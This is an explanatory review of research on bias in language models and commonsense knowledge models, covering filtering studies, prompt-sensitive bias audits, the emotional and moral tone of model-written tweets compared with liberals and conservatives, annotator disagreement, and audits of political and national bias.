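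The first two rows of the table cast doubt on the claim about amplification. The second version of COMeT was fine-tuned only on triples that the classifiers rated neutral, yet its output was barely more neutral than the first version's. Most of its positive and negative statements must therefore come from something other than the triples that the filter removed. One possible source is the text on which GPT was first trained, and another is the requirement that COMeT answer every question.

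In the news item, Zhou still recommends a filter between the data and the model. Pujara would rather correct biased entries than remove them, which might avoid the loss of quality, but the article describes no method. Speer's narrower filter, which relied mainly on Wiktionary's own labels, caused no significant change in ConceptNet's benchmark results. Those benchmarks differ from human ratings of new triples, but the result suggests that removing slurs reduces quality less than removing every entry with a positive or negative tone.

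Morstatter and Mehrabi, who worked on the 2021 paper, also contributed to a follow-up, *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?* (Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022). The team trained versions of COMeT from different combinations of three language models and two commonsense databases. Larger language models were more nuanced in their biases, but in some categories, such as the "utility" of religions, they were more biased than smaller ones. Melotte and colleagues attribute this to the greater knowledge large models gain in their initial training. That fits the filtering trial, and it means that cleaning the database can solve only part of the problem. The team again measured bias with sentiment and regard, so their results are subject to the errors of both measures.

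### Measuring bias in current models

Anyone can look up an offending triple in ConceptNet, but a large language model has no such list, so researchers have to ask it questions and score the answers, and the wording of the questions can change the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models would use for a person with, for example, long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to the prompts of earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias.

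Models also differ. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten models from nine companies childish sentences such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and asked them to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 assigned stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more often than feminine ones to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five showed no significant difference. The result for Claude was no longer significant when they left out three control sentences that state the writer's sex.

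If the questions and the models vary this much, different tests may disagree on which model is most biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, checked this by running ten published or purpose-built tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected bias. The two with the most direct questions about stereotypes found almost none, because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The eight tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

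One possible explanation is that the ten models were too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests became more internally consistent, but they still did not agree with each other. The tests probably measure different things. Models usually favoured women when choosing between equally qualified job candidates, but tended to follow the stereotype when making up a description of a person in a given occupation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates based on their names, which may well be the right response but left it without a score.

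One of the ten tests, BOLD, measures the sentiment of text that a model writes freely, much as Mehrabi and colleagues did with the story generator. It found only slight bias (0.06), compared with 0.57 for the test based on invented people. When Guey and colleagues split BOLD's questions into two halves, the models' ranking on one half did not predict their ranking on the other.

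## Whose emotions and moral tone do language models reproduce?

In a 2024 study that Lerman co-wrote, language models poorly matched the tone of both American liberals and conservatives. The team had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. The emotions in nearly all the models' tweets differed more from each group's than the two groups' emotions differed from each other. On COVID-19, the models were closer to liberals. In a 2026 test, two newer models had a different fault: they were too negative.

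### The same opinion in two tones

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, use two messages in favour of masks to distinguish tone from opinion. One calls every mask a badge of honour that shows love for the community. The other mourns the lives lost because people did not wear masks. An opinion survey would record the same answer for both writers, and earlier studies had used survey questions to compare models with social groups.

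Zihao He and colleagues call their own measure affective alignment, the degree to which the mix of emotions or moral sentiments in a model's text matches that in a human group's text. They expect it to matter when models moderate online discussions. For example, a model with a conservative moral outlook might leave up a comment that masks are a personal choice, while one with a liberal outlook might remove it. The study doesn't test this, because it measures only what models write.

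### From tweets to a score

The human text came from two collections of American tweets, one about COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021 and one about abortion from January 2022 to January 2023. The researchers classified each user as liberal or conservative by the political slant of the news outlets they shared. They divided the tweets into about 50 narrow topics, such as mask mandates or fetal rights, and dropped any topic with fewer than 1,000 tweets from either side.

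Each model then wrote 2,000 tweets per topic in response to ten differently worded prompts, such as "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet." In a second round, the researchers steered the models by prompting them for tweets from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint.

One classifier scored every tweet, human- or machine-written, for eleven emotions, including anger, joy and optimism. A second classifier scored the tweets for five moral foundations, each with a positive and a negative side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Averaging the scores gives a distribution for each topic and each source of tweets.

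The alignment of a model f with a group g over n topics is

S(f, g) = (1/n) Σ (1 − JSD(P, Q)),

where P is the model's distribution on a topic and Q is the group's. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance,

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)),

where m is the average of p and q for each emotion. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Suppose there are only two emotions, hope and anger. A group's tweets are split evenly between them, (0.5, 0.5), and a model's are mostly hopeful, (0.9, 0.1). The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3). The two sums are about 0.168 for the model and 0.126 for the group, and half their total is 0.147. The square root of that is about 0.38, so the alignment is 1 − 0.38, or about 0.62.

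This formula treats all emotions as equally different. If a group's tweets expressed only joy, a model that expressed only love would score 0, the same as one that expressed only sadness. He and his colleagues therefore weight the emotions by their positions on Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that places similar emotions close together. Joy and love have a proximity of 0.875, joy and anger 0.5, and joy and sadness 0. They don't weight the moral foundations this way.

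### Closer to liberals, but not close

Zihao He and colleagues used the similarity between liberals and conservatives on Twitter as their standard for good alignment. Nearly all the models were less similar to each group than the two groups were to each other. This standard is demanding because the two groups used the same website and often reacted to the same events, while the models had only a topic to go on. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect the difference between real tweets and tweets written on request, rather than politics.

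All the models were significantly closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. He and colleagues suggest that the models learned about the pandemic largely from social media, where liberal views are more common, and about abortion from a longer and more balanced record. They did not examine any training data to check this. A model could also score closer to liberals without having learned from them if liberals' tweets about the pandemic were milder in tone.

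Steering had almost no effect on base models, which have learned only to continue text. It worked better on the 12 instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow requests. On COVID-19, it brought eight of them closer to the group they were asked to imitate, but all 12 remained closer to liberals, even when the prompt asked for a conservative tweet. GPT-3.5, one of the more advanced models in the study, was the least aligned with both groups even after steering.

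Asking for a conservative viewpoint also tended to bring models closer to liberals. The tweets about mask mandates suggest why. By default, the two models for which He and colleagues show the full mix of emotions, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat, wrote with much more optimism and much less anger and disgust than either liberals or conservatives. Asking for a conservative viewpoint made their tweets more negative, which He and colleagues see as an implicit association of conservatives with negative emotion. That may be right, but the change also brought the tweets closer to how people in general wrote about masks.

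### Should a model match anyone's tone?

Zihao He and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic statistical tendency, and explicitly not unfairness or prejudice. They do not say that a model should match any group, or all groups equally. They think matching a group's tone could help in mental health support or teaching but could do harm in a court or a news report. A chatbot that answers questions about masks less angrily than Twitter users would is probably working as it should.

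USC Viterbi's own account, *Not Feeling It* (2024), is less careful, reporting a "persistent liberal bias" without saying that this appeared only on COVID-19. In the same article, Zihao He says that an AI's emotional bias could affect the fairness of content moderation, which is a reasonable concern but not a finding.

The human data in the comparison are also narrow. Twitter users don't represent the public as a whole, and the method can only classify those who share links to news outlets. The data are also split unevenly, with about 78,000 tweets on mask mandates from conservatives and about 324,000 from liberals, though this doesn't directly distort the comparison because each group has its own distribution.

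As with the commonsense databases, the results depend on imperfect classifiers. The emotion classifier scored 0.71 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, and the moral one scored 0.71 on some of the COVID-19 tweets. He and colleagues argue that such errors matter less because they used the same classifiers on human and model tweets. This is true only if the classifiers make similar errors on both. Suppose people and a model both write angrily 30 per cent of the time, but the classifier detects 90 per cent of the anger in human tweets and only 60 per cent in the model's more formal ones. The measured rates would be 27 per cent for people and 18 per cent for the model, even though the true rates are equal. Both classifiers were trained on human writing, so this could happen.

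### When people disagree about tone

Even a perfect classifier would need someone to decide which tweets are angry or offensive. Developers usually ask several people to label each text and keep the majority's answer. Lerman has studied how this practice affects labelers who disagree with the majority.

In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) used three collections of texts that people had labelled for offensiveness, irony or toxicity. They trained one model on the majority labels and another, called AART, to predict each person's label. AART represents a text as a list of numbers and adds a second list for the person reading it, so it can predict different labels for the same tweet depending on the reader.

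They then compared the models' accuracy for the quarter of labellers who agreed least with the majority and for everyone else. The model trained on majority labels was less accurate for these dissenters by 0.14 on offensiveness, 0.14 on irony and 0.20 on toxicity. With AART, the gaps were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.05, so it halved the gap on offensiveness and removed most of it on toxicity. This reduction is more informative than the gap itself, because a model that predicts the majority's answer is bound to do worse for people who often reject it. The dissenters are not a social group, though, and Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell careless labels from sincere disagreement.

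In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024), Anand, Mokhberian, Lerman and colleagues examined texts that are hard for a model to learn, which automatic checks often flag as mislabelled. In three collections of offensive or hateful posts, models trained on majority labels were less confident where annotators disagreed (correlations of 0.37 to 0.45). The team then trained a model using each annotator's labels and identity. On the texts that were hardest for the majority-label models, it was more confident about the minority's labels than about the majority's. One example is "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", which the majority called offensive and the minority did not.

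So some of the apparent noise is a consistent difference of opinion. But the approach needs many labels from each person. In the collection where people labelled only about 17 posts each, the model learned only one label with confidence for over three-quarters of the disputed texts.

### Imitating smaller communities

Lerman's later work replaces "liberal" and "conservative" with communities that people form themselves. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) studied six groups of Twitter users who discuss dieting and body image, from supporters of eating disorders to their critics. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each group's tweets and compared it with a copy that had no such training but had 250 of the group's tweets in its prompt.

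Using the Jensen-Shannon measure again, they found that the trained copy was closer to the group's emotional tone for most communities. An expert compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and preferred the trained copy's tweet in 248. However, the untrained copy was at a disadvantage because the researchers cut each example tweet in its prompt to 20 tokens, or word fragments. This kind of alignment is clearly unsuitable for a public chatbot, since a better model of a pro-anorexia community reproduces its harmful messages more faithfully. Chu and colleagues intend such models for research and for finding communities at risk.

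*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models could be steered to answer multiple-choice questions as members of particular Reddit communities would. It used 30 pairs of contrasting communities, such as parents and people who choose not to have children. The questions test knowledge of a community's views more than its tone. Most models did better when the prompt included the community's sample answers on the same topic, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with just the community's name. Unlike in the dieting study, further training generally worked less well than examples in the prompt.

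The best models chose the expected answer about 65 per cent of the time, and Chen and colleagues give 81 per cent for human experts. The two figures are hard to compare because, in their description of the human test, the expert figure is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance rather than the percentage of correct answers. It also combines the judgements of four people, who could skip communities they did not know. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the expected answers, so the test may favour similar models.

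### Newer models

He and colleagues also cite separate work by Lerman, Kai Chen and others, which found that most language models lean left on a wide range of issues and that further training can easily change the views they express. The models in the 2024 study are now old. A much larger audit from January 2026 found a political lean in more recent models, but it did not measure tone.

That audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), had 16 models classify sentences that differed only in the name of the politician, country or company. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label. For instance, if a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. A change of label is therefore an error, so "bias" has a stricter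 meaning here than in Lerman's study.

For each name e and sentence s, they calculate

δ(e, s) = (score of e in s − average score in s) / standard deviation in s,

and then average over sentences. Higher scores mean more favourable labels. Left-wing and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, and right-wing and far-right ones −0.052. Western countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. The preference for Western countries persisted in Chinese and Russian, and Russian and Chinese names scored lower in their own languages than in English.

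These scores show the direction of a preference better than its size, because dividing by the standard deviation puts every sentence on the same scale, whether changing the name shifts the model's answer a lot or hardly at all. The audit covers only models with openly available weights, such as Llama and Qwen, not GPT or Gemini.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, returned to tone and COVID-19. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro news articles from 2020 and asked for Reddit-style comments. They compared the results with 9,947 real comments from 207 communities, using GPT-5 to label the tone of both. About 22 per cent of the real comments were sarcastic. They counted a generated comment as a match if it had the same tone as any of the real comments on the article, of which there were at most five.

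| Information in the prompt | Sarcastic, 2.5 Pro | Sarcastic, 3.1 Pro | Tone matched, 2.5 Pro | Tone matched, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 37% | 35% | 36% | 31% |
| Article and community's name | 30% | 28% | 35% | 34% |
| Name, description and step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 23% | 31% | 31% |

Both models were also too negative. Their average error was close to zero where the real reaction was negative, but they still tended to write something negative where it was neutral or positive. Random guesses would err by similar amounts in both directions. This is the opposite of the optimism in the 2024 study, but it does not prove that models have become more negative, because Wen and colleagues asked for Reddit comments on specific articles rather than tweets on a general topic. The models may have been imitating Reddit's reputation for negativity.

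The bottom row of the table also shows a weakness in affective alignment. With the most information, both models produced almost exactly the right amount of sarcasm overall but were no better at matching the tone of reactions to a particular article. Lerman's measure compares only the overall mix on each topic, so a model could get a perfect score even if it wrote cheerfully about deaths and sadly about recoveries.
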